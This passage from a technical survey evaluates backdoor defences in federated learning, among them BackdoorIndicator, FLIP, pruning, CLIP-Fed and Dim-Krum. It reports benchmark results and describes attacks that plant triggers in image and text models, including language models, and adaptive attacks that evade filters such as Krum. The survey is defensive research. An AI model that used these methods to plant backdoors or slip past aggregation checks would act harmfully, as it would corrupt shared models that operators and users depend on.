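Honest training should make the model forget the planted rule that some unrelated picture is a bird. An honest client trains on birds labelled "bird" and frogs labelled "frog", and nothing in that data supports the rule. A malicious client trains on triggered images labelled with the target class. These images are also unusual inputs for that class, so training on them helps preserve the planted rule, which assigns other unusual inputs to the same class.

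Li and Dai first observed this outside federated learning. They planted a backdoor triggered by striped walls, stopped training it, and then planted a second one with a pixel-pattern trigger and the same target class. The first backdoor survived while they trained the second, but faded quickly when they didn't. They caution that this may not hold for every pair of backdoors, and they have no theory to explain it.

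A round with BackdoorIndicator works as follows:

1. The server takes, for example, 800 images from CIFAR-100 to protect a CIFAR-10 model. It gives each a random CIFAR-10 label, because it doesn't know which class an attacker might target.
2. It trains the shared model on these images, with a penalty for moving far from the original parameters, and sends the result to the clients.
3. The clients train as usual and return their models.
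4. For each class, the server measures how many of the images with that label the returned model still assigns to it. If the highest of these accuracies exceeds 95%, the server rejects the client and treats that class as the likely target.

With ten classes, each label has about 80 planted images. If a client's model still predicts "bird" for 78 of the 80 images labelled "bird", the client would score 97.5% and fail the check.

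Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network with running averages from the training data. The planted images shift these averages, so the server stores two sets. It sends the model out with the ordinary averages and restores the other set for the check. When the server planted random noise without keeping separate averages, clean accuracy was about 70% instead of 85%.

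With a pixel-pattern backdoor planted late in training, BackdoorIndicator caught 99.2% of malicious updates and lowered the ASR from 78.3% to 15.5%, with little change in clean accuracy. It was weaker against backdoors planted earlier and against attacks designed to last. In the worst case, it caught 16.8% of malicious updates and left the ASR at 19.6%, about the same as the 20.6% without a defence. On a milder non-IID split with a fast-learning attacker, the server caught 89.6% of malicious updates, but the ones it missed were still enough for an ASR of 56.2%.

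BackdoorIndicator also rejected between 15% and 41% of honest updates in the main CIFAR-10 tests. *Coward* (2025), which proposes a different planted task, offers a likely reason: neural networks tend to assign out-of-distribution inputs to arbitrary classes with high confidence. If an honest client's model has forgotten the planted task and classifies every unfamiliar image as a frog, it scores 100% on the unfamiliar images that happen to be labelled "frog", and the server rejects it.

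An attacker who knows about the check can first train on clean data to erase the planted task and then insert the backdoor. This reduced detection to 53.0% and raised the ASR to 39.1%. Adding norm clipping raised detection to 75.3% and lowered the ASR to 9.9%, because erasing the task requires a large change to the model.

To use the defence on another modality, the operator has to replace the out-of-distribution set. On images, the set doesn't need to be chosen very carefully. Even with random noise, the defence caught 90% of malicious updates, although false positives rose to 41%. Noise or unrelated sounds might work for speech recognition.

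Li and Dai tested only images, and text is more difficult. If the planted sentences consist of words that clients rarely use, honest training will hardly change those words' embeddings. The planted task could then survive in honest clients' models too, and the check would reject those clients. Sentences made of common words avoid this problem but may not be unusual enough. It's uncertain whether an ordinary phrase added to a film review is as unusual for the model as a pixel patch added to an image. The class-by-class check is also hard to apply to next-word prediction.

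### Reconstructing the trigger

FLIP runs the defence on the honest clients, which already have clean data. Each client searches for patterns that would cause the current shared model to make mistakes, then trains its copy to ignore those patterns.

The search, known as trigger inversion, uses the same stamping formula as an attacker who adds a patch. For a target class $y_t$, the client looks for a mask $m$ and pattern $\delta$ that minimise

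$$\ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta),\,y_t\big)+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is small when the stamped images fool the model, and the second penalises large masks. Covering most of the picture can fool any classifier, but a small patch is often enough if the model has a backdoor, so the penalty steers the search toward the attacker's trigger or something similar.

The client stamps the reconstructed trigger onto its own images, keeps their correct labels and trains on them along with the untouched images. Its update then counteracts malicious updates by moving the shared model away from the backdoor. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs of source and target class, so the client first searches over the ten targets, which takes less compute, and then concentrates on promising pairs. It can search only from source classes it has images of, and with non-IID data there may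 be only a few.

Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP with four malicious clients out of ten in every round. The results for their two harder datasets and for plain digits were as follows.

| Defence | MNIST: clean accuracy / ASR | Fashion-MNIST: clean accuracy / ASR | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% / 100% | 80.4% / 100% | 77.8% / 84.7% |
| Krum | 97.6% / 0.1% | 73.2% / 20.0% | 40.3% / 18.8% |
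| RFA | 98.5% / 100% | 85.7% / 100% | 79.4% / 63.1% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% / 20.6% | 74.6% / 35.4% | 74.9% / 68.7% |
| FLIP | 96.6% / 1.9% | 73.0% / 17.7% | 71.3% / 22.9% |

They write that all existing defences fail in this setting, but Krum did better than FLIP on MNIST by both measures. FLIP's advantage is clearest on CIFAR-10, where Krum stopped the attack about as well but ruined the model's accuracy. FLIP also had help that the other defences lacked, because in these tests its finished model declined to answer when its confidence was below 30% or 40%, depending on the dataset.

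The paper also proves that training on recovered triggers cannot make the model easier to fool, as long as the recovered trigger is close enough to the real one. The proof covers a linear model with one honest and one malicious client. The tests used fixed patches, so they don't show whether the search would find natural triggers such as sunglasses.

Gradient search suits images because pixel values are continuous. The gradient gives the effect of making each pixel slightly brighter or darker, so the client can take a small step, recalculate and repeat. Words are discrete, so the client cannot take a small step from "film" towards "movie". Trying every trigger is also infeasible, because a three-word trigger from a 50,000-word vocabulary has $50{,}000^3$, or about $10^{14}$, possibilities, before considering where to insert it.

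There are several substitutes, each with a drawback:

- **Search among embeddings.** Embeddings are continuous, so gradients work there, but the search usually ends at a point that belongs to no word. Replacing it with the nearest word may lose the effect.
- **Use gradients to shortlist words.** The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each replacement would help, and the client tests the best few. This can miss phrases whose words work only in combination.
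- **Search over mixtures of words.** The client gives every word a probability, adjusts the probabilities by gradient and gradually forces a single choice. The model may respond to a blend of words that it would never meet in real text.
- **Generate candidates with a language model.** This yields fluent phrases, but only ones that the generator happens to propose.

In text, the size penalty also needs replacing, for example with a penalty on the number of added words. Audio values are continuous, so gradients work directly, but the client would have to optimise one sound over many positions and penalise its loudness or length instead of the mask size. Even then, the search may find a faint hiss that causes misclassification for reasons unrelated to the attack. In tables, gradients work for numerical columns but not for categories such as device type.

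### Pruning

The server can also leave the updates unchanged and repair the shared model after aggregation. Fang and Chen divide such repairs into fine-tuning, pruning and distillation. They say that each works only if it erases the backdoor completely, and that an attacker can design a backdoor that is hard to erase.

Pruning removes parts of the network. One version removes neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs, because neurons that serve a backdoor often are. The server can find these neurons using its own clean data, or it can ask clients to rank neurons by activity. Asking clients avoids the need for server data, but malicious clients can submit false rankings. Both approaches assume that the backdoor and the ordinary task use separate neurons, and an attacker can prevent this by building the backdoor into neurons that the task needs.

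Repair also lowers accuracy. In Fang and Chen's tests without an attack, FedAvg reached 71.7% on CIFAR-10. Two distillation methods, FedDF and FedRAD, reached 70.0% and 68.6%, and the pruning method FedMV reached 63.3%.

Lockdown prunes during training instead. Each client trains only part of the network, and the server keeps the parameters that enough clients retained. Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues compared it with their own method in *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, using IID data and 10% malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, a fairly deep network, the ASR was 6.3% and clean accuracy matched FedAvg's. With a smaller network of about 540,000 parameters, the ASR was 69.5% and clean accuracy fell from 79.5% to 53.7%. On Fashion-MNIST with a small network, the ASR was 69.0%.

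Wilkerson and colleagues think that agreement among clients is a less reliable guide in small models. If they are right, Lockdown would be a poor choice for the even smaller networks used on tabular data. Lockdown needs no new inputs for text or audio, but activity-based pruning needs ordinary examples of the new modality. Defenders using pruning must also decide again what to remove, because a transformer has attention heads and embeddings instead of image filters.

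### Purification with an image-text model

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher has never learned the backdoor, the student should gradually lose it. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach…* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP as the teacher. CLIP learned from image-caption pairs to represent images and text in the same space, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names.

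The CLIP-Fed framework combines this with a filter. Before training, the server creates a dataset without using any client's images, by having a multimodal language model generate pictures from descriptions such as "a frog partially obscured by leaves". The server then adds noise to the spatial frequencies that visible patches disturb most, so the pictures partly imitate triggered ones but keep their correct labels.

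In each round, the server filters the clients' models by clustering, much as FLAME does, and averages the rest. It then cleans the result in two steps. The first adjusts the part of the network that turns an image into features. It pulls the features of each picture toward CLIP's typical image and text features for the same class and pushes them away from those of other classes. The second trains the whole model with the loss

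$$\mathcal L=\ell_{\text{class}}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{CLIP}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{shared}}\big),$$

where $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification error and the second term measures how far the shared model's predicted probabilities are from CLIP's.

Gai and colleagues simulated 100 clients with non-IID data from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. They ran four attacks: a fixed patch, DBA, and two that target the network's most sensitive layers. The results below are averaged over the four attacks and include FedCPA, a defence that compares clients' most important parameters.

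| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy / ASR | CIFAR-10-LT: clean accuracy / ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 78.5% / 55.0% | 71.4% / 43.4% | 44.3% / 53.7% |
| FLTrust | 75.6% / 35.0% | 65.4% / 29.5% | 40.9% / 26.7% |
| FLAME | 72.3% / 3.6% | 68.6% / 5.4% | 44.2% / 10.3% |
| FedCPA | 77.7% / 19.8% | 72.0% / 3.8% | 48.3% / 0.9% |
| CLIP-Fed | 80.2% / 1.6% | 72.5% / 2.5% | 45.3% / 0.3% |

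CLIP-Fed had the lowest ASR on all three datasets, although FedCPA was three points more accurate on CIFAR-100. The ASR gap widened with more attackers. When 30% of clients used the fixed patch on CIFAR-10-LT, the ASR was 90.2% with FedCPA, 8.2% with FLAME and 4.7% with CLIP-Fed.

It is less clear how much of this is due to CLIP. On CIFAR-10, removing the feature step raised the ASR for the fixed patch from 2.6% to 6.3%, and removing the distillation step raised it to 7.4%. Gai and colleagues did not test the filter without CLIP, or CLIP without the filter. The datasets also suit CLIP as a teacher, since CIFAR's classes are everyday animals, vehicles and objects that it can already recognise by name. CLIP would help less with a model of unusual medical scans.

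Both the helper model and the generated dataset have to change with the modality. A pretrained language model could replace CLIP for text classification, and a model trained on captioned recordings could do so for sound. Network traffic and tables are harder, because columns mean different things in different datasets and a helper's pretraining may not cover them. The noise step would have to be redesigned for text, which has no spatial frequencies. A helper that the operator downloads could also contain a backdoor.

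### Server data and privacy

Several researchers object to defences that put data on the server, which federated learning is meant to avoid. Gai and colleagues argue that FLTrust requires central access to client data, and Wilkerson and colleagues call its assumption of representative clean data unrealistic. Cao and colleagues reply that a hundred examples are enough and that employees can produce and label them. BackdoorIndicator's data requirement is even easier to meet, because it can use public images.

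The reply largely answers the privacy objection, since a hundred sentences typed by staff reveal nothing about the clients. The objection about representativeness is stronger. Cao and colleagues drew the root dataset from the clients' pooled data and then removed it from the clients, which a real operator couldn't do. When they tested biased root data, they varied only the share of one class. They didn't test differences in style, such as employees writing more formally than customers, which matter more for text and speech than for digits. Labelling tumour scans also costs much more than labelling digits.

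Giving the server access to individual updates may weaken privacy more than having it hold its own data. FLTrust needs the direction of each client's update, and BackdoorIndicator has to run each client's model, so neither works with ordinary secure aggregation. CLIP-Fed's filter doesn't either, though its cleaning steps need only the averaged model. FLIP's server only averages the updates, so it needs no data and could use secure aggregation, but every honest client has to run the trigger search, which is a considerable burden for a phone.

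## What tests on image data show

On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.5$, FLAME kept the average ASR at 1.8% in tests by Abacha and colleagues. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, which used the same dataset and $\alpha$, the ASR of a fixed patch was 84.2% with FLAME and 58.2% with plain averaging. Abacha and colleagues had 20 clients, all of which took part in every round, while Dao and colleagues had 100 and drew ten per round. Because results for one defence can differ this much on the same image dataset, a difference between its results on images and text may not be due to modality.

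### Choices that decide the result

To test a defence, researchers divide a dataset among simulated clients, make some of them malicious, train a model with the defence switched on, and measure clean accuracy and ASR. Dao and colleagues found that published work differs on nearly every setting. Values of $\alpha$ range from 0.2 to 0.9, and the number of attackers and the share of poisoned examples also vary. *Color Matters* (2026) reports that the colour of the trigger also affects an attack's success.

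Papers also differ in when the attackers take part. Some tests are single-shot. In others, an attacker takes part every few rounds, or all the attackers take part in every round for a period. Dao and colleagues let the server draw clients at random, so some rounds have several malicious clients and others have none. Fang and Chen also select clients at random, because they consider it unrealistic to guarantee a fixed number of attackers per round.

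How clients are selected affects DBA in particular, because each of its clients holds only a piece of the trigger. With random selection and plain averaging, DBA's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 37.8%, about 20 points lower than with a complete patch of the same number of pixels. When Dao and colleagues made the attackers take part together, as in the original tests, DBA became stronger and lasted longer.

Attacks designed to last are more durable when the malicious clients share a dataset. Neurotoxin, for example, avoids the parameters that honest clients change most, which each malicious client estimates from its own data. Clients with different data make different estimates, so their combined updates cover more of the network and honest training overwrites more of the backdoor.

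The starting model and the length of the test also affect the results. Dao and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 rounds without attackers, to a clean accuracy of 74.0%. They then ran each defence for 300 rounds so that the model could adjust to it, attacked for 300 rounds and continued honest training for another 300. A much shorter attack would favour defences that only slow a backdoor down.

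With a higher server learning rate $\eta$, the backdoor enters the model faster but also disappears faster once the attack stops. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6, although they used 0.1 for the defences that have this setting.

### Measuring detection and persistence

The ASR can change sharply from one round to the next, so Dao and colleagues report its average over the last 30 rounds of the attack and its highest value in any round. When the robust learning rate (RLR) was used against a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, the average was 11.3% and the highest value was 100%. Reporting only one of these numbers would make RLR look either very good or useless.

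A backdoor has a lifespan of zero if its ASR is not above 50% in any round after the attack. This can happen because the backdoor faded at once or because it was never strong. Under plain averaging, DBA had a lifespan of zero on CIFAR-10 because its ASR never exceeded 46.1%.

Two further measures describe filters:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{malicious updates discarded}}{\text{all updates discarded}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{malicious updates discarded}}{\text{all malicious updates}} .$$

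Suppose two of ten clients are malicious, and a filter discards four updates, one of them malicious. Its precision is 25% and its recall is 50%. It also discards three of the eight honest updates, so its false-positive rate is 37.5%.

Whether such a filter helps depends on how recall compares with the false-positive rate. With $m$ malicious and $h$ honest updates, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, malicious updates make up

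$$\frac{m(1-R)}{m(1-R)+h(1-F)}$$

of what remains. This is smaller than their original share only if $R>F$. In the example, the share falls from 20% to one in six. If the filter had discarded four honest updates and no malicious ones, the share would have risen to one in three.

### Errors in earlier code

Dao and colleagues also read the published code of earlier attacks and found several mistakes. Most attacks added the trigger after normalisation, which rescales pixel values before they enter the network. A real attacker can only change the picture itself, before this step. The code for A3FL let triggered inputs take values between −2 and 2, although Dao and colleagues say that valid inputs lie between 0 and 1. When they corrected the range, the attack became much less effective.

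The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade filters, miscalculated the distances that DeepSight uses for clustering, so DeepSight caught fewer malicious updates than it should have. Neurotoxin's code used the same dataset to train and test the backdoor. It also tested a narrower task, making the model misclassify one class as one other class, while most papers make it misclassify every class as the target.

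The mistakes in A3FL and 3DFed both favoured the attack, so a paper that proposes an attack may underestimate the defences it tests. In the abstract of a newer version of the benchmark, Dao and colleagues report that bugs in the official code of several attacks inflated those attacks' results. They add that most attacks need so much training time that a server could exclude them by setting a deadline. IBA, for instance, makes malicious clients train a trigger generator until it reaches a set ASR. Dao and colleagues warn that their own code may also contain mistakes.

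### The benchmark's results for aggregation rules

The main tests used two image datasets. For CIFAR-10, 100 clients trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, with ten clients per round. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, 3,550 clients trained LeNet, a much smaller network, with 30 per round. In both cases, the attacker controlled 10% of clients and poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in each batch. *BackDFL* makes a similar comparison for federated learning without a central server.

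The table gives the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack, first for CIFAR-10 and then for FEMNIST.

| Aggregation rule | Fixed patch | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% / 65.2% | 46.6% / 91.6% | 96.9% / 60.1% | 100% / 97.6% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% / 66.9% | 46.8% / 93.8% | 90.0% / 64.7% | 100% / 98.0% |
| Median | 59.5% / 26.4% | 50.7% / 88.5% | 98.9% / 53.7% | 100% / 99.8% |
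| Trimmed mean | 82.6% / 85.6% | 57.3% / 93.0% | 100% / 86.2% | 100% / 99.9% |
| RFA | 81.0% / 99.4% | 54.0% / 96.5% | 99.4% / 98.6% | 100% / 99.5% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% / 98.3% | 14.5% / 95.0% | 100% / 97.0% | 100% / 99.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% / 0.2% | 32.5% / 96.5% | 31.9% / 3.4% | 100% / 100% |
| RLR | 11.3% / 0.2% | 2.8% / 0.0% | 64.5% / 0.2% | 60.8% / 73.9% |

On both datasets, the trimmed mean, RFA and FoolsGold did worse against the fixed patch than no defence. The server's learning rate may explain part of this on CIFAR-10. The backdoor lasted 263 rounds after the attack under FedAvg but only 20 under the trimmed mean, and Dao and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared low and high learning rates. If FedAvg moved the model a tenth of the way to the average each round while the trimmed mean moved it all the way, the two results differ in step size as well as in aggregation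 rule.

Krum was the most effective rule against the patch on CIFAR-10, and on FEMNIST it tied with RLR. But the edge-case attack on FEMNIST had an ASR of 96.5% under Krum, higher than under plain averaging, so the results of Dao and colleagues don't support their description of Krum as reliable against multi-shot attacks for every trigger.

How the rules rank also depends on how the attackers take part. In the single-shot test on CIFAR-10, with enlarged updates, the ASR was 99.4% under FedAvg, 0.8% under the trimmed mean and 0% under norm clipping. Krum failed this test, as already described. The trimmed mean and Krum swapped ranks even though the photographs, network and kind of trigger were the same.

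IBA, which trains a generator to produce its triggers, reached an ASR of at least 97.6% under every rule except RLR. Part of this success doesn't require a backdoor, because the optimised triggers can also fool an honestly trained model. On CIFAR-10, they reached an ASR of up to 60% before the malicious clients had sent any poisoned updates. A defence that only inspects or limits updates can't remove this weakness, so an ASR of 60% under IBA may mean that the defence blocked everything it could.

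RLR had the lowest ASR under IBA on both datasets, but its figures are hard to interpret. In all five multi-shot tests on CIFAR-10, its ASR reached 100% in at least one round. On FEMNIST, its clean accuracy was only 27.9% even without attackers, compared with 73.3% for norm clipping, 70.8% for the trimmed mean, 68.2% for Krum and 10.2% for FoolsGold. A model that has learned little can have a low ASR because it rarely predicts the target class.

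### Filters on photographs and handwriting

Dao and colleagues tested six filters, including RFLBAT, which this report hasn't yet described. They gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't have, and it discarded exactly that many. Its precision and recall were therefore equal, and it discarded nothing in rounds without attackers. The results for the fixed patch were as follows.

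| Filter | CIFAR-10: precision / recall | FEMNIST: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1% / 11.5% | 13.5% / 69.4% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% / 10.4% | 58.1% / 93.7% |
| RFLBAT | 26.3% / 36.2% | 18.1% / 23.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% / 83.0% | 26.3% / 26.3% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% / 66.6% | 29.5% / 42.7% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% / 20.0% | 10.6% / 21.4% |

DeepSight had the lowest recall on CIFAR-10 and the highest on FEMNIST, while Multi-Krum ranked first on CIFAR-10 and fourth on FEMNIST. Both datasets contain small images and were tested under the same attack, yet recall differed between them by 83 points for DeepSight and 57 for Multi-Krum. A gap of this size between images and speech, for example, would therefore not be enough to show that modality was responsible.

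The CIFAR-10 test has ten classes and an artificial split, while the FEMNIST test has 62 classes and a natural split by writer. The tests also differ in their networks, the number of clients per round and the size of the patch, and the FEMNIST figures cover only 100 rounds. DeepSight's improvement on FEMNIST may come from the split. DeepSight looks for clients whose data covers few classes. A Dirichlet split with $\alpha=0.5$ produces many honest clients like this, whereas most people in FEMNIST write many different characters.

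As in Li and Dai's test, FLAME helped the attacker on CIFAR-10 by removing a larger share of the honest updates than of the malicious ones. When ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round, rounds with any malicious clients have about 1.5 on average, or 15% of the updates. Removing updates at random would therefore give a precision of about 15%, but FLAME's was 4.1%. Its precision and recall imply that it removed roughly 47% of honest updates and 11.5% of malicious ones. This would raise the malicious share of the remaining updates to about 23%, which fits the higher ASR.

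By the same calculation, BackdoorIndicator rejected nearly every honest update on CIFAR-10. It also missed a third of the malicious ones, so most of the updates it accepted were malicious, and the patch had an ASR of 81.6%. Against DBA, it caught every malicious update and the ASR was 2.1%, but its precision was 13.7%, about what a server would get by rejecting every update. On FEMNIST, it rejected 99.1% of updates in rounds without an attacker, and clean accuracy was 61.3% instead of 74.8%. Li and Dai reported false-positive rates of 15–41% in their main tests of the method, so either the settings or the implementation must differ considerably.

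High recall doesn't guarantee protection. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught between 82% and 85% of malicious updates for all five attacks, yet the attack success rate was 12.2% for the patch, 35.4% for the edge-case attack, 60.5% for A3FL and 100% for IBA. Over 300 rounds, about 55 malicious updates would have got through. Multi-Krum's recall hardly changed between attacks, although Dao and colleagues write that detection falls to nearly random levels against A3FL and IBA. On FEMNIST, its recall against IBA did collapse, to 0.2%.

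How much a filter lowers clean accuracy also varies between tests. DeepSight lowered it by 1.1 points on FEMNIST, while Fang and Chen measured a drop from 71.7% to 64.3% on CIFAR-10.

### Clients whose images differ in style

A Dirichlet split gives clients different proportions of each class but draws every client's images of a class from the same source. In practice, one hospital's scanner may produce darker images than another's. *DoBlock*, by Tan, Li and colleagues, studies this kind of difference, called domain skew, in which the distribution of inputs for a given label, $P(x\mid y)$, varies between clients.

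The tests used two image collections. Digits combines four sources of numerals, including scanned handwriting, computer-generated digits and photographed house numbers. PACS contains paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Each test had 20 clients, spread evenly across the collection's four sources or styles, and 40% of the clients in each group were malicious. All clients took part in every round, and the attack ran during the last 100 of 200 rounds.

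The table gives the average ASR over the four styles. Multi-Metrics is a filter that scores models on three distance measures at once. MASA makes each client's model unlearn the ordinary task and looks for models that react abnormally.

| Defence | Patch: Digits | Patch: PACS | DBA: Digits | DBA: PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.4% | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| FLAME | 95.9% | 100% | 94.3% | 7.0% |
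| Multi-Metrics | 33.4% | 99.5% | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| RFA | 99.4% | 77.3% | 100% | 27.4% |
| Lockdown | 32.1% | 54.0% | 34.3% | 16.4% |
| MASA | 34.9% | 12.0% | 41.8% | 11.0% |
| DoBlock | 0.7% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

Against DBA, Multi-Metrics would be a good choice on Digits but useless on PACS, while the reverse holds for FLAME. Tan and colleagues also used different networks for the two datasets, a small convolutional network for Digits and ResNet-18 for PACS. They fixed the random seed, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

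An average over styles can hide large differences within one model. With Multi-Metrics, the patch's ASR was 3.1% on MNIST's digits and 53.9% on the computer-generated ones. Clean accuracy varied even more with FLAME on PACS. It was 99.7% on photographs but 41.7% on sketches, where FedAvg reached 88.9%. FLAME probably discarded many honest clients that held sketches, yet the patch still had an ASR of 100%.

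Tan and colleagues also report robustness accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly. This helps distinguish a model that ignores the trigger from one that classifies poorly in general. On Digits, Lockdown's ASR was 32.1%, but it classified only 44.9% of triggered images correctly because its clean accuracy was 53.6%.

The paper's own defence, DoBlock, doesn't share the classifier. Clients share only a small module that adjusts an image's style, such as its contrast and texture, and each client trains a private model to classify the result. A malicious client's classifier never reaches anyone else, so it can't pass on the link between trigger and target class. DoBlock also had the highest average clean accuracy, 90.2% on Digits and 92.3% on PACS.

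DoBlock's low ASR follows largely from this design. Clients that trained alone would also be safe from one another's backdoors, but Tan and colleagues don't include that baseline, so it isn't clear how much the shared module improves accuracy. None of the eight attacks they tested was designed to work through that module. The method also gives each client its own classifier rather than one shared model, which doesn't suit a company that wants to give its model to new users who have no labelled data.

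### Attackers who know the defence

The attackers in these comparisons didn't adapt to the defence they faced. By contrast, *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending its own.

They compare attacks by how far malicious updates lie from honest ones:

$$\delta=\big\lVert\,\mathbb E[\bar\Delta_{\text{honest}}]-\mathbb E[\bar\Delta_{\text{malicious}}]\,\big\rVert_2 ,$$

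where each $\bar\Delta$ is the average update of the group. Filters and robust aggregation work well when $\delta$ is large, because the malicious updates stand out or the rule limits them. Repairing the model afterwards works well when $\delta$ is small, because a little training on clean data can undo a small change. If filtering stops every attack with $\delta>\delta_1$ and repair stops every attack with $\delta<\delta_2$, the attacker can succeed only between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences have $\delta_2\ge\delta_1$, which leaves no such gap.

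Their attack on Krum illustrates how an attacker finds the limit. It starts from the average malicious model $w_m$ and the average honest model $w_b$ and submits

$$w'=c\,w_m+(1-c)\,w_b .$$

The attacker simulates Krum with different values of $c$, halving the search interval up to ten times, and submits the model closest to $w_m$ that Krum would still select. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, one malicious client was enough for an ASR of 97.3%. One was also enough against norm clipping, two against FLAME and four against Multi-Metrics. With eight malicious clients, the ASR was above 98% for all seven defences tested.

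Such an attacker is stronger than any likely to exist, since real clients don't see one another's updates. These failures therefore don't prove that the defences would fail in practice. However, *Bypassing Krum* (2026) also reports ASRs of about 98% or more on three image datasets for an attack designed around Krum's selection rule. On CIFAR-10, the ASR is over 90 points higher for an attacker who plans for Krum than for one who ignores it.

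The proposed remedy combines an existing defence with a repair step. The server trains the averaged model on 2,000 clean images, about as many as one client holds. It temporarily uses a high learning rate, and it limits the size of each training step so that the model doesn't break down. The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with identically distributed client data and eight of 20 clients malicious.

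| First defence | ASR alone | ASR with repair | Clean accuracy with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 98.3% | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 99.98% | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 99.3% | 35.5% | 79.6% |

Fenaux and colleagues call these three combinations undefeated, but they count a defence as broken only when the ASR reaches 50%. With Multi-Metrics, more than a third of triggered images still receive the attacker's label. Clean accuracy, about 85% without a defence, also falls. The three combinations left ASRs of 12.6% to 37.9% on a Dirichlet split with $\alpha=0.5$, and 11.7% to 37.1% on MNIST. Two other combinations failed. Two malicious clients broke repair paired with a median-based rule, and four broke repair paired with norm clipping.

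The theory also describes an attack by a single number, $\delta$. Two backdoors with the same $\delta$ may not be equally easy to remove, because one may occupy parameters that training on clean data hardly changes. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack against the first defence is also the best against the combination, but this holds only if repair depends on distance alone. They did test Neurotoxin, which targets parameters that clean training hardly changes, and its ASR stayed below 4%. They also attacked the repair step on its own by enlarging malicious updates until the backdoor survived, and a single malicious client reached an ASR of 87.5%. But the adaptive attacks they used on the combinations were designed to get past only the first defence, not both steps. Their tests covered only images, and the repair step would need a clean dataset for each new modality.

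### The benchmark's text models

Researchers still commonly test defences on familiar image datasets. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), for example, evaluates a new defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Dao and colleagues, however, included two text tasks. They used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next word in Reddit comments, and ALBERT, a small transformer, to classify tweets from Sentiment140 as positive or negative.

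They first trained the Reddit model for 5,000 rounds and the tweet model for 2,000 without attackers. For the next 200 rounds, malicious clients, again 10% of the total, used model replacement and poisoned all of their training examples. The Reddit backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". The tweet backdoor made the model answer "positive" whenever a tweet opened with a certain sentence about the writer.

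On both tasks, the attack success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for the 200 honest rounds that followed. On Reddit, it fell by less than one percent in the last 50 rounds. The tweet classifier lost more than three percent of its clean accuracy when the attack began, but gradually recovered.

Backdoors in the text models lasted longer than the fixed patch on FEMNIST, which had a lifespan of only 48 rounds under FedAvg, but the experiments differed in more than the type of data. The image attackers sent updates of ordinary size and poisoned less than a third of each batch, while the text attackers enlarged their updates and poisoned every example. The text models also had far more clients, so an honest client with data relevant to the trigger would rarely take part.

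The 2025 version of the benchmark reports no defence results for either text task. Norm clipping and the trimmed mean would be natural defences to try first, because they kept the attack success rate of enlarged updates below 1% on both image datasets.

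## Text classifiers and next-word predictors

Other researchers had tested defences on text before Dao and colleagues published their benchmark, with discouraging results. Zhang, Su and Sun (2022) concluded in *Dim-Krum* that backdoors are harder to filter out of text models than out of image models. They supported this with a theorem and measurements, and designed an aggregation rule for text.

### A theorem about one parameter

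Their explanation rests on relative backdoor strength, $r=|\Delta|/\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is the shift a backdoor causes in a parameter and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of honest updates. Suppose honest updates to the parameter follow a normal distribution, and the poisoned update is another draw from that distribution plus $\Delta$. A filter that looks for the update farthest from the honest mean makes a mistake when an honest update lies farther out than the poisoned one. The chance of this is

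$$P_{\text{error}}=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt2}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

To derive this, measure distances in units of $\sigma$. The honest update deviates from the mean by $\varepsilon_1$ and the poisoned one by $r+\varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The filter errs when $(r+\varepsilon_2)^2<\varepsilon_1^2$, which is the same as

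$$(r+\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_1)(r+\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1)<0 .$$

The two factors are independent, and each has mean $r$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$. Each is therefore positive with probability $\Phi(r/\sqrt2)$ and negative with probability $\Phi(-r/\sqrt2)$. The product is negative when exactly one factor is negative, which can happen in two ways.

The filter's chance of error is about 0.50 for $r=0.1$, roughly the same as random guessing, and falls to about 0.36 for $r=1$ and 0.03 for $r=3$.

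A real filter adds up squared differences over many parameters. For a set $A$ of parameters, Zhang, Su and Sun prove that

$$P_A<\frac{4}{D^2}\sum_{i\in A}\left(\sigma_i^4+\sigma_i^2\Delta_i^2\right),\qquad D=\sum_{i\in A}\Delta_i^2 ,$$

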